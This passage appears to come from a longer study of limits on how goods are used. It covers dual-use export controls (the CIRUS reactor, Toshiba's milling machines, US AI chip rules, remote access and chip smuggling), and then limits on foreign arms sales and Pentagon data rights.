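A survey about delays counts only projects that somebody started, which could explain why these answers seem to conflict with the mouse study, in which removing DuPont's terms increased research by about 30%. A scientist who chose another topic because a Cre-lox mouse was too hard to obtain would have had no delay to report. DuPont also combined its patents with tight control over who received Cre-lox mice, and the estimated increase was larger for those mice than for OncoMice, which the Jackson Laboratory was already sending out.

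Scientists sometimes refuse to share materials for reasons unrelated to use limits. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed American geneticists for a 2002 article in *JAMA*, and 47% of those who had asked other academics for data or materials behind published work had been refused at least once in three years. Among geneticists who admitted withholding something, 80% said it took too much effort to produce, and about half wanted to protect their own chance to publish.

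## Dual-use exports: an Indian reactor, Japanese milling machines and AI chips

The Broad Institute could restrict what companies did with CRISPR because it held the patents. A government can restrict the use of goods it neither invented nor owns, by requiring a licence to export them. The goods in this section are dual-use, like the Vantablack coating. Arms sales come under separate rules.

### How an export licence limits use

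Export controls start with a list of items that may need a licence. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to keep the Commerce Control List and to require licences for the items on it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many entries define an item by something measurable, such as the accuracy of a machine tool or the speed of a chip. Whether a listed item needs a licence usually depends on its destination. The EU's Regulation 2021/821 sets a common list for all member states, whose national authorities issue the licences.

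An exporter applying for a licence names the buyer, the final user and the intended use. It often has to attach an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares and signs who will use the goods and for what. EU law requires this statement for a licence covering a single customer, unless the national authority waives it. A chemical company might declare that a pump is for its fertiliser plant at a named address, and promise not to use it to make weapons and not to resell it without consent. The licence covers only the transaction described in the application. The authority can add conditions, such as regular reports or a right to inspect the site.

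No list can include everything a weapons programme might need, so both systems also have catch-all rules for unlisted goods. American law requires a licence for almost any item if the exporter knows it is for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for certain missiles. A similar rule covers specified goods for military use in some countries, including China. "Knowledge" includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. The Commerce Department can also tell a company that a particular sale needs a licence.

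Under the EU regulation, an exporter that is aware of a forbidden use must notify its national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. The catch-all for military use applies mainly to countries under an arms embargo. Since 2021, another catch-all has covered unlisted surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

The catch-all rules are the closest export law comes to a pure use limit. An exporter may send an unlisted pump to a fertiliser factory without a licence, but needs one to send the same pump to another factory in the same town if it knows that factory is making nerve gas.

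American officials visit some buyers before a licence is granted or after the goods arrive. They can confirm that a machine is at the declared address, but finding out what it made last month is harder. They also need the host government's cooperation. If they cannot complete a check, the Commerce Department can put the buyer on a public list that makes further sales harder.

American controls also apply to goods after they leave the United States. A Malaysian company that resells an American machine to China may need an American licence, even if it never dealt with the original exporter. EU law mostly regulates the export itself and then relies on the buyer's promises in the end-use statement. The maximum American criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation.

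### A reactor for "peaceful purposes"

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor as development aid. The United States sold India about 20 tonnes of heavy water for the reactor, which was named CIRUS (Canada-India Reactor, United States). Heavy water slows neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. India promised Canada that the reactor and its products would be "employed for peaceful purposes only", and the American heavy-water contract contained a similar limit.

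Neither agreement defined "peaceful" or provided for international inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects civilian nuclear sites, did not yet exist. The reactor started up in 1960 and could produce up to about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. India made much of the reactor's fuel and built its own plant to separate the plutonium.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had broken no promise. This argument was more plausible then than it sounds today, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both been testing nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India had not signed, even promised its members the benefits of peaceful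 explosions, although it barred those without nuclear weapons from making the devices themselves.

Both suppliers had anticipated the problem. American officials told India in 1970 that using plutonium from CIRUS in a peaceful explosive would violate the heavy-water contract. Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wrote to Indira Gandhi in 1971 that such a use would force Canada to reassess its nuclear cooperation. Gandhi declined to interpret the agreements in advance for what she called a hypothetical case. India had never agreed to the suppliers' reading of the promise.

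The suppliers' argument was still the stronger one, because a device that can move rock can also destroy a city, whatever its maker intends. Raja Ramanna, who led the Indian team, said in 1997 that the test had not been all that peaceful. But the suppliers had no court to take their argument to, and a ruling could not have undone India's use of the plutonium.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. That hurt India's power programme, which relied on Canadian designs, but CIRUS kept running on Indian fuel. India no longer needed its supplier to run the reactor, just as the laboratories that could breed their own mice no longer needed theirs. India shut CIRUS in 2010 under a later agreement with the United States.

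The suppliers then rewrote their terms. Canada announced in December 1974 that its customers would have to rule out nuclear explosives for any purpose. The United States wrote a similar ban into its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, require a buyer's government, whatever its motives, to give formal assurances "explicitly excluding uses which would result in any nuclear explosive device".

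The guidelines also required IAEA inspection of what members supplied and restricted its transfer to other countries. A country could still run an imported reactor under inspection while using its own uranium and engineers to build a bomb elsewhere. Canada and the United States therefore began requiring inspection of all a customer's nuclear activities, and the whole group adopted that condition in 1992.

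These rules work as long as the major suppliers follow them. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement that buyers open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, although India had openly tested nuclear weapons and kept its military sites closed.

### Milling machines in a Leningrad shipyard

The suppliers of CIRUS exported it knowingly, but the milling machines that Toshiba Machine sold to the Soviet Union should never have left Japan. Toshiba Machine was a Japanese toolmaker, and the electronics company Toshiba owned just over half of it. In 1981 it agreed to sell four nine-axis milling machines to a Soviet trading organisation for about $17 million. The machines could cut large ship propellers to very precise shapes, and a smoother propeller makes a submarine harder to hear. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer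 controls.

Japan and Norway belonged to COCOM, a committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated a technology embargo on the Soviet bloc. Its rules barred the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more axes at once. Toshiba Machine's export application described a machine limited to two, and the Japanese trade ministry approved it. The machines reached the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad in 1982 and 1983, and four smaller ones followed.

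COCOM restricted exports according to the machine and its destination. A buyer could have promised to make propellers only for merchant ships, but no Western inspector could have verified this at the shipyard. With an outright ban, officials had to check only what was in the crate and where it was going, although the Japanese ministry did not check the contents.

The sale came to light through Hitori Kumagai, who had worked in Moscow for Wako Koeki, a small trading company that helped arrange it. After falling out with his employer, he wrote to COCOM in December 1985 with the details. The Japanese ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. Japanese officials established what had happened only in 1987, after pressure from Washington and an investigation in Norway, and by then the machines had been cutting propellers for several years.

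In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen (about $16,000), roughly a thousandth of the price of the machines, and gave two of its executives suspended prison sentences. The deadline for prosecuting the original shipments had passed, so the case was based on later exports of parts and software. The Japanese government also banned the company from exporting to communist countries for a year.

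The political consequences were far more severe. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The parent company's chairman and president resigned, although nobody had shown that the parent knew of the sale. The parent also published apologies in American newspapers. In 1988 Congress banned imports of Toshiba Machine's products for three years and stopped federal agencies from buying most of the parent's goods for the same period. Japan lengthened prison terms for illegal exports.

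How much harm the sale did is less certain. American politicians spoke of spending tens of billions of dollars to recover the US Navy's lead in detecting submarines. But Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived, and the Walker spy ring had been telling Moscow for years how easily the navy could hear them. Norwegian police also reported that other Western companies, including a French one, had sold the Soviet Union similar machines.

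### AI chips: from the diffusion rule to the H200

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips that can train a chatbot or help design a missile, with no change to the hardware. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China by requiring licences. In January 2025, the Biden administration's last month, it extended the requirement to most of the world.

Under the framework, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, about 18 close allies could buy AI chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. The rule also added a control on model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. The control covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", according to *Public Information for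 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS set the threshold at models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and exempted open weights, which anyone can download.

Chip and AI executives warned that the rule would hold back development, and EU officials feared losing access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. GAO decided in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

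Policy on China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits, and three months later it reversed that decision (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026 it went further and opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below two ceilings, one for memory speed and one for "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16), below the ceiling of 21,000.

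Several of the rule's conditions restrict how the chips are used. An exporter must confirm that they are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Forbidden users may not get remote access to the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The exporter must also submit the buyer's procedures for screening customers and a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places.

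Exports to China also must not delay American orders. Total exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, measured in total processing performance (TPP). If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could send China at most 500,000.

BIS can check the conditions on a chip's performance more easily than the ban on military use. Before shipment, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each batch to confirm its performance. Once the chips are running in a Chinese data centre, the ban depends largely on a Chinese company's willingness to screen its customers and report them honestly. BIS promises to confirm the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but a laboratory test cannot show how a chip will later be used.

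American approval did not guarantee delivery. House committee records show that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

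China was also deciding, case by case, which imports to allow. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them.

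### Renting a chip instead of buying it

A Chinese firm could rent chips in Malaysia that Nvidia could not have shipped to Shanghai, because BIS did not treat selling computing power over a network as an export. BIS reached that conclusion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its terms. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, which is about 760 H200s at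 15,800 each.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and work as one. An operator with ten unconnected sites could therefore rent Chinese companies 700 H200s at each site, 7,000 in all, without reaching it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether the rule would count them together.

The rule also covers a later change of use, even by someone who had no part in the original sale. Patent law gave Lexmark no such power over its used cartridges, and a contract would not have bound a second owner. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements can be contested.

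The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It also formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the entry for model weights. Closed weights are therefore no longer a separate category on the control list, although the catch-all rules on weapons can still apply to them.

| American rule | Limit on use | Limit on buyer or place |
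|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule (January 2025, removed November 2026) | Little beyond existing weapons rules | Licences for most of the world, with easier terms for allies |
| H200 rule (January 2026) | No military or weapons use; limits on sharing models trained on the chips | Case-by-case review for China and Macau; no access for forbidden parties |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | No large-scale computing service for certain customers without a licence | Customers are those based in, or owned from, China and other embargoed countries; five more countries need licences |

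BIS classes the remote-access rule as an end-use control, but the customer's nationality triggers it. If a Chinese supermarket chain used enough chips to forecast its sales, the data centre would need a licence, just as it would for a Chinese weapons laboratory. This makes the rule broader than its purpose requires but much easier to enforce, since data-centre operators know who their customers are but may not know what they are computing. The diffusion rule also worked mostly by country. Another measure, from September 2025, extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half-owned by them, but the department suspended it until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

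### Smuggling

A ban on selling chips to China works only if chips sold elsewhere don't end up in China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into the country in 2024 and 2025. Such figures are rough, and a 2025 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In the six months to May 2026, BIS approved licences for almost twice as many chips as the smuggling estimate for 2024 and 2025.

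In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. According to prosecutors, workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and shipping papers misdescribed the goods. Some of these methods resembled Toshiba Machine's. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty, and the government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

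False end-use statements are another route. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would finally receive their equipment. The servers were worth about $390 million, and officials believed they might contain Nvidia chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), citing NBC.

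*U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that House Democrats are asking whether officials mishandled a diversion inquiry involving Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia during these years, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

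### Should chips report where they are?

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The options include inspections, statements by the company and "pings", in which a chip responds to a signal from a computer at a known place.

Pings rely on the speed of light, which in optical fibre is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a chip a random number and gets a correctly signed reply four milliseconds later, the signal had at most two milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. From Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip signs the reply with a secret key stored inside it, which stops another device from answering in its place. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, because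 a congested network also causes delay.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction in technical talks as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

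Opponents also fear losing exports. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and the company answered that its chips had none and should never have any. A location check doesn't have to let anyone read a customer's data or turn off a chip, but the customer has to trust the manufacturer that it doesn't. Three security firms argue that reliable checks would instead help exports by speeding up approvals and opening new markets. Sputnik notes that all three develop location technology and would profit from the law.

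Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version a House committee passed in March provides for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a buyer could move chips back before the inspectors came. Inspections are also only one of several methods the department could choose. The department would have up to a year to impose the first requirements, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable". These are fair criticisms of inspections, though a buyer would find it harder to prepare for frequent, unannounced pings.

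According to Paktechstan's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to add the bill to the annual defence act, along with two others. One would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the final text. Beijing had condemned the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

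Nvidia has meanwhile weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Such software could show that a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre is still in Malaysia. An auditor would also need the data centre's customer records to learn whether a Chinese company is renting the chip, and would need to see the work itself to learn what the company is using it for.

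## Arms contracts: limits on foreign buyers, few on the home military

American rules on AI chips try to keep goods with civilian uses away from foreign militaries. That approach makes no sense for fighter jets, which only armed forces buy. When the United States sells weapons abroad, it restricts which military purposes the buyer may use them for and who the buyer may transfer them to. American forces buy many of the same weapons with few such restrictions.

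### What a foreign buyer agrees to

The Arms Export Control Act governs these sales. The U.S. Code's *Purposes for which military sales or leases by the United States* lists the purposes for which friendly countries may buy American weapons: internal security, "legitimate self-defense", stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and collective action under the UN Charter or at the UN's request. Armed forces in less developed countries may also use American equipment to build public works. The Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles* requires buyers to agree not to use the weapons for any other purpose without the President's consent. If a sale sets narrower terms, those apply instead.

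The Act does not define self-defence or internal security. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* (2012) notes that the President or Congress must therefore decide what the terms mean in each case. Almost every government that goes to war says it is defending itself, so the Act's general list of permitted uses seldom settles a dispute over whether a particular use is allowed.

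The rule on retransfer is more definite. A buyer may not pass weapons to anyone outside its own government without the President's consent, and the President may not consent unless the United States would supply the new recipient directly. Congress gets advance notice of large transfers and can block them. The threshold for major equipment is $14 million for most recipients and generally $25 million for NATO members and five other allies. A $20 million transfer of American tanks to Morocco would therefore require notice to Congress, but the same transfer to Poland normally would not.

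A buyer that commits a "substantial violation" can lose American credit. If it misused the weapons, it can also lose cash sales and deliveries already on order. These penalties apply only if the President or Congress formally determines that a violation occurred, and the Congressional Research Service found no such determination between 1976 and 2012. Presidents could more easily suspend a government-to-government sales contract, since every such contract lets the United States do so when the national interest requires. Ronald Reagan suspended Argentina's contracts for five months in 1982, after it used American equipment to invade the Falkland Islands.

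Congress had gone further in 1975, when it cut off arms to Turkey for using American equipment in its invasion of Cyprus. Turkey responded by taking control of American bases on its territory, and Congress lifted the embargo in 1978.

### Checking where the weapons are

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks weapons that American companies sell abroad under licence. As with dual-use goods, officials may check a buyer before granting the licence or after delivery. In fiscal year 2025 they began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, 27% of them unfavourably, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. The year before, the unfavourable share was over a third, according to the law firm's *Defense export checks find continued problems*.

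Refusal to cooperate was the most common problem in 2025, with 55 cases. In nine cases, officials could not confirm that the foreign company or agency existed. The department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose which exports to check, so these figures do not mean that a quarter of all licensed arms exports are diverted.

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the government itself supplies. US embassy officials make at least one routine check every quarter. Once a year they also count the most sensitive items, such as night-vision devices and certain missiles, by serial number. These counts can show that a missile is missing, but not what the buyer hit with the ones it fired. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) repeats the agency's 2022 finding that the monitoring was not designed to detect forbidden uses. Officials had learned of 12 possible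 violations from news reports or social media.

In February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations. The State Department is responsible for investigating them, but the tracking system showed no investigation status or findings for 76 of them. In one case, an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile, and the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it.

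Since 2019 the State Department had reported three violations to Congress. Two involved vehicles that a hostile armed group was using and one involved poor security, so none concerned the buyer's own use of a weapon. Officials also suspected a buyer of using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes, but the State Department found no violation because the sale documents had not clearly defined the limits. GAO examined 12 incidents closely and found that American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the incidents were under investigation.

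Even counting the weapons supplied to a foreign military is difficult during a war. *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reports that in November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the closely monitored items in Israel, down from 69% before the war in Gaza. Officials could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already deployed much of the equipment.

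### Cluster munitions for Israel

Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Barak recounts in *Doomed to be violated?* that the United States refused Israel's requests for them after the 1967 war, so in 1970 Israel began a crash programme to make its own. The United States later supplied Israel with American cluster munitions, and in December 1976 the two governments made a secret agreement on their use. According to an April 1978 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the agreement was thought to allow them only in all-out war and against well-entrenched targets.

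Israel used cluster bombs in Lebanon in 1978. An American official said publicly that Israel had violated its restrictions, but that arms supplies would continue. *Israeli Use of CBUs* (1978), an internal U.S. Department of Defense memo, advised against leaving the matter to the State Department and against suspending all weapons covered by special agreements. It considered asking Israel for new assurances, which it judged insufficient, or asking Israel to explain how the violations had happened and whether it would punish anyone. The strongest option it left open was to send American experts to review Israel's procedures.

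Israel used the weapons in Lebanon again in 1982. That July the Reagan administration told Congress that Israel might have violated its agreements, and it stopped shipments of cluster ammunition. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Reagan halts shipment of cluster bombs to Israel pending review*, Israel said in its defence that Syria's entry had turned the fighting into a "full scale war" and that Israel had fired only at military targets. The first claim closely matches the reported terms of the 1976 agreement.

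Reagan soon made the suspension indefinite. The State Department's spokesman stressed that this was a policy decision and not a legal finding, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Reagan in policy decision suspends indefinitely delivery of cluster bombs to Israel*. A later report, *State Department explains reason for holding up jets sale to Israel*, notes that the law allowed the President or Congress to rule on the violation but required neither to do so. A formal finding would have put Israel's other American weapons at risk. By avoiding one, Reagan could punish the use of a single weapon and decide separately about the rest.

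The ban ended in 1988, after Israel gave assurances that it would not use the weapons against civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bomb Sales to Israel OKd*. In 2006 Israel again fired large numbers of cluster munitions into Lebanon. Arms Control Today reported the State Department's preliminary finding that there "could have been some violations". Barak argues that Israel probably complied with the 1976 agreement if it is read flexibly, but that the agreement's terms were so outdated that Israel would inevitably break them if they were read strictly.

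The suspension was a weak sanction because Israel could make its own cluster munitions, and it depended far more on American aircraft. Reagan had held back F-16 and F-15 fighters for a few weeks in 1981, and he delayed another 75 F-16s around the time of the cluster ban, according to The New York Times. The United States had plenty of leverage over Israel but was unwilling to use much of it to enforce this limit.

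### Long-range missiles for Ukraine

The limits on Ukraine's missiles were stricter than the law of self-defence. A country under attack may strike military targets on the attacker's territory, so the general purposes in the Arms Export Control Act would have allowed attacks on Russian airfields. But the United States sent Ukraine HIMARS rocket launchers in June 2022 only after Ukraine promised not to fire them into Russia. President Biden wanted to avoid a direct war between Russia and NATO.

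Longer-range missiles came with similar limits. Britain supplied its Storm Shadow in May 2023, and in spring 2024 the United States sent a version of its ATACMS missile that can fly about 300 kilometres. Ukraine could use them in Crimea, which its suppliers regard as Ukrainian, but not across the Russian border.

This limit was much easier to police than the one on cluster bombs. Anyone could see on a map whether a strike had crossed the border, and Russia had a strong incentive to display the wreckage. The United States had also secretly modified the HIMARS launchers so that they could not fire long-range missiles, the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2022. Ukraine needed more missiles, and American intelligence to aim them, and could have lost both by breaking its promise.

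Biden relaxed the limits as the war changed. In May 2024, when Russia was attacking the Kharkiv region from positions just over the border, he let Ukraine hit those positions with shorter-range American weapons. He allowed ATACMS strikes inside Russia that November, after North Korean troops joined the Russian side. Ukraine hit an arsenal in the Bryansk region on 19 November and fired Storm Shadows into Russia the next day.

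The Trump administration tightened control again. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had been reviewing proposed strikes inside Russia for months and had blocked ATACMS launches. The review also covered the British Storm Shadow missile because it relied on American targeting data. By November 2025 Ukraine was again announcing ATACMS strikes on Russian territory. It was also attacking Russian refineries and airfields with long-range drones it had built itself, which no foreign supplier could restrict.

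### Swiss ammunition for German guns

Switzerland's dispute with Germany was about retransfer. In 2022 Germany gave Ukraine Gepard anti-aircraft vehicles and asked Switzerland to let it send about 12,000 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition from German stocks. Swiss law required buyers to sign a declaration that they would not re-export arms without permission, and it barred arms exports to countries at war. The Swiss government refused, arguing that a neutral state had to treat both sides alike. Germany's vice-chancellor, Robert Habeck, said he could not understand the decision. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland turned down similar requests from Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands.

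Germany asked Switzerland first and accepted its refusal, so there was no breach to judge. Switzerland could not have recovered the ammunition if Germany had sent it anyway. But Germany puts the same kind of condition on its own arms exports, and Poland had to seek its consent before sending Leopard tanks to Ukraine. Germany could hardly expect its customers to respect those conditions if it ignored a supplier's.

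The refusal delayed Ukraine's ammunition but did not block it permanently. Germany ordered 300,000 rounds from the German arms maker Rheinmetall, which set up a new production line and delivered the first rounds in September 2023. Meanwhile, Swiss arms makers worried about losing customers. "Our neighbouring countries no longer buy from us," the Swiss lawmaker Brigitte Haeberli-Koller said in December 2025, Revill reported for Reuters. She was arguing for looser rules, so she may have overstated the loss.

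Parliament passed looser rules that month, and 54.3% of voters approved them on 29 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). The new law allows exports to 36 partner states if the exports are compatible with Swiss neutrality and with foreign and security policy. Switzerland could supply a partner at war under the same conditions, according to Keaten's *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026), but direct deliveries to Ukraine remain barred.

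Buyers will no longer need Swiss consent for every retransfer, though the Swiss government can still demand a declaration when neutrality or security requires one. Germany's freedom to pass on future Swiss ammunition will therefore depend largely on whether Switzerland asks for a declaration at the time of sale. The Swiss government may also depart from the export criteria in exceptional cases. If it does so by ordinance, the ordinance can last up to four years and be renewed once (Swiss Federal Assembly, 2026).

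### The same weapons in American hands

The US Army has fired ATACMS missiles at targets in Iraq without needing permission from their manufacturer, now part of Lockheed Martin. Lockheed Martin also did not decide whether Ukraine could fire them into Russia. A government set the limit in each of the three cases.

American forces have also accepted limits on cluster munitions. In 2008 the Pentagon set itself a rule that after 2018 it would stop using those that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, but it dropped the deadline in 2017.

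The standard clauses in the Pentagon's purchasing rules limit what the government may do with a company's drawings and software, but they don't let the company choose which lawful operations its weapons are used in. Terms that restrict military use may still exist, since the parties can negotiate special licences and many weapons contracts are secret. But no traditional weapons maker is publicly known to have invoked such a term, even during unpopular wars.

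A weapon's manual may give the maximum speed at which an aircraft can release a bomb, or the maximum temperature at which a missile can be stored. Those limits concern whether the weapon will work safely, and they apply whether or not the manufacturer would approve of the attack.

A company that objects to a weapon can stop making it. Textron, which made cluster bombs for the US Air Force, announced in 2016 that it would end production, citing falling orders and the political climate. The Air Force could still use the bombs it already had.

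Google faced a similar choice over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software that identifies objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains why Google probably had no right to cancel. Standard defence contracts require a company to keep working during a dispute, which commercial contracts seldom do. Officials also rate contractors' performance at least once a year and consult the ratings when they award new work. Google kept working on Maven, did not seek a follow-on contract, and later won other defence business.

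A patent would not let the maker avoid these terms. As with copyright, the owner can claim compensation from the government but cannot get a court order to stop the use, even if the user is a contractor working for the government with its authorisation. A weapons maker therefore could not use its patents to keep its missiles out of a war, although AT&T could use its patents to keep amplifiers out of cinemas.

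### Drawings, software and repair

Defence contracts do restrict technical data, such as the drawings, specifications and manuals for making or maintaining a weapon. Under the Pentagon's standard clauses for military equipment, the government's rights to this data depend mainly on who paid for development.

| Who paid for development | What the government may do with the data | What the maker can still control |
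|---|---|---|
| The government | Use and share it for any purpose | Very little |
| Both | Use it for any government purpose, including giving it to a rival for government work | Commercial use by others, normally for five years |
| The maker | Use it internally, but not to manufacture the item, and share it only in limited cases such as emergency repairs | Who else can use it to make or repair the item |

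The middle row is a field-of-use restriction, since it separates government work from commercial work. But government work includes every military operation, so the restriction affects a rival that wants to sell to airlines without limiting how the military uses the technology. The government also normally gets full rights to manuals for operating and maintaining equipment, whoever paid, but these rights do not cover detailed manufacturing data.

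Software follows a similar pattern. If a company developed a program for military use entirely at its own expense, the standard terms let the government run it on one computer at a time. The company can charge for more copies, but the terms are the same whether the military uses the program to plan training exercises or air strikes.

These limits protect a large part of the maker's income. Operating and supporting a weapon, which includes fuel, crews, parts and repairs, typically accounts for about 70% of its lifetime cost. A rival with the drawings could bid for the parts and repairs, so a maker that keeps the drawings to itself can charge more. Lexmark used a chip in its cartridges for much the same purpose.

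Trope describes the problems this has caused the military. A 2006 GAO report found that the Army and Air Force had been unable to change their maintenance plans for several systems, including the C-17 transport and the F-22 fighter, because they lacked rights to the data. The same thing happened with the F-35 fighter, and in 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called the failure to secure its maintenance data "acquisition malpractice".

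In 2025, the Army began seeking the right to repair its equipment in new contracts. Both houses of Congress included repair provisions in their versions of the defence act for 2026, but negotiators dropped them from the final text after contractors objected. The contractors argued that they would invest less in new technology if the government could give their designs to competitors. This argument has some merit when a company paid for the design itself, but much less when taxpayers paid for it.

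### Why the home government gets different terms

Two allied governments can obey the same law and still want different things. Ukraine was entitled to hit Russian airfields, but the United States would have shared the consequences if Russia had retaliated against NATO. Limits on how Ukraine could use American weapons gave the United States a say in that decision. The United States needs no such limits on its own army, because the President can order the army not to fire.

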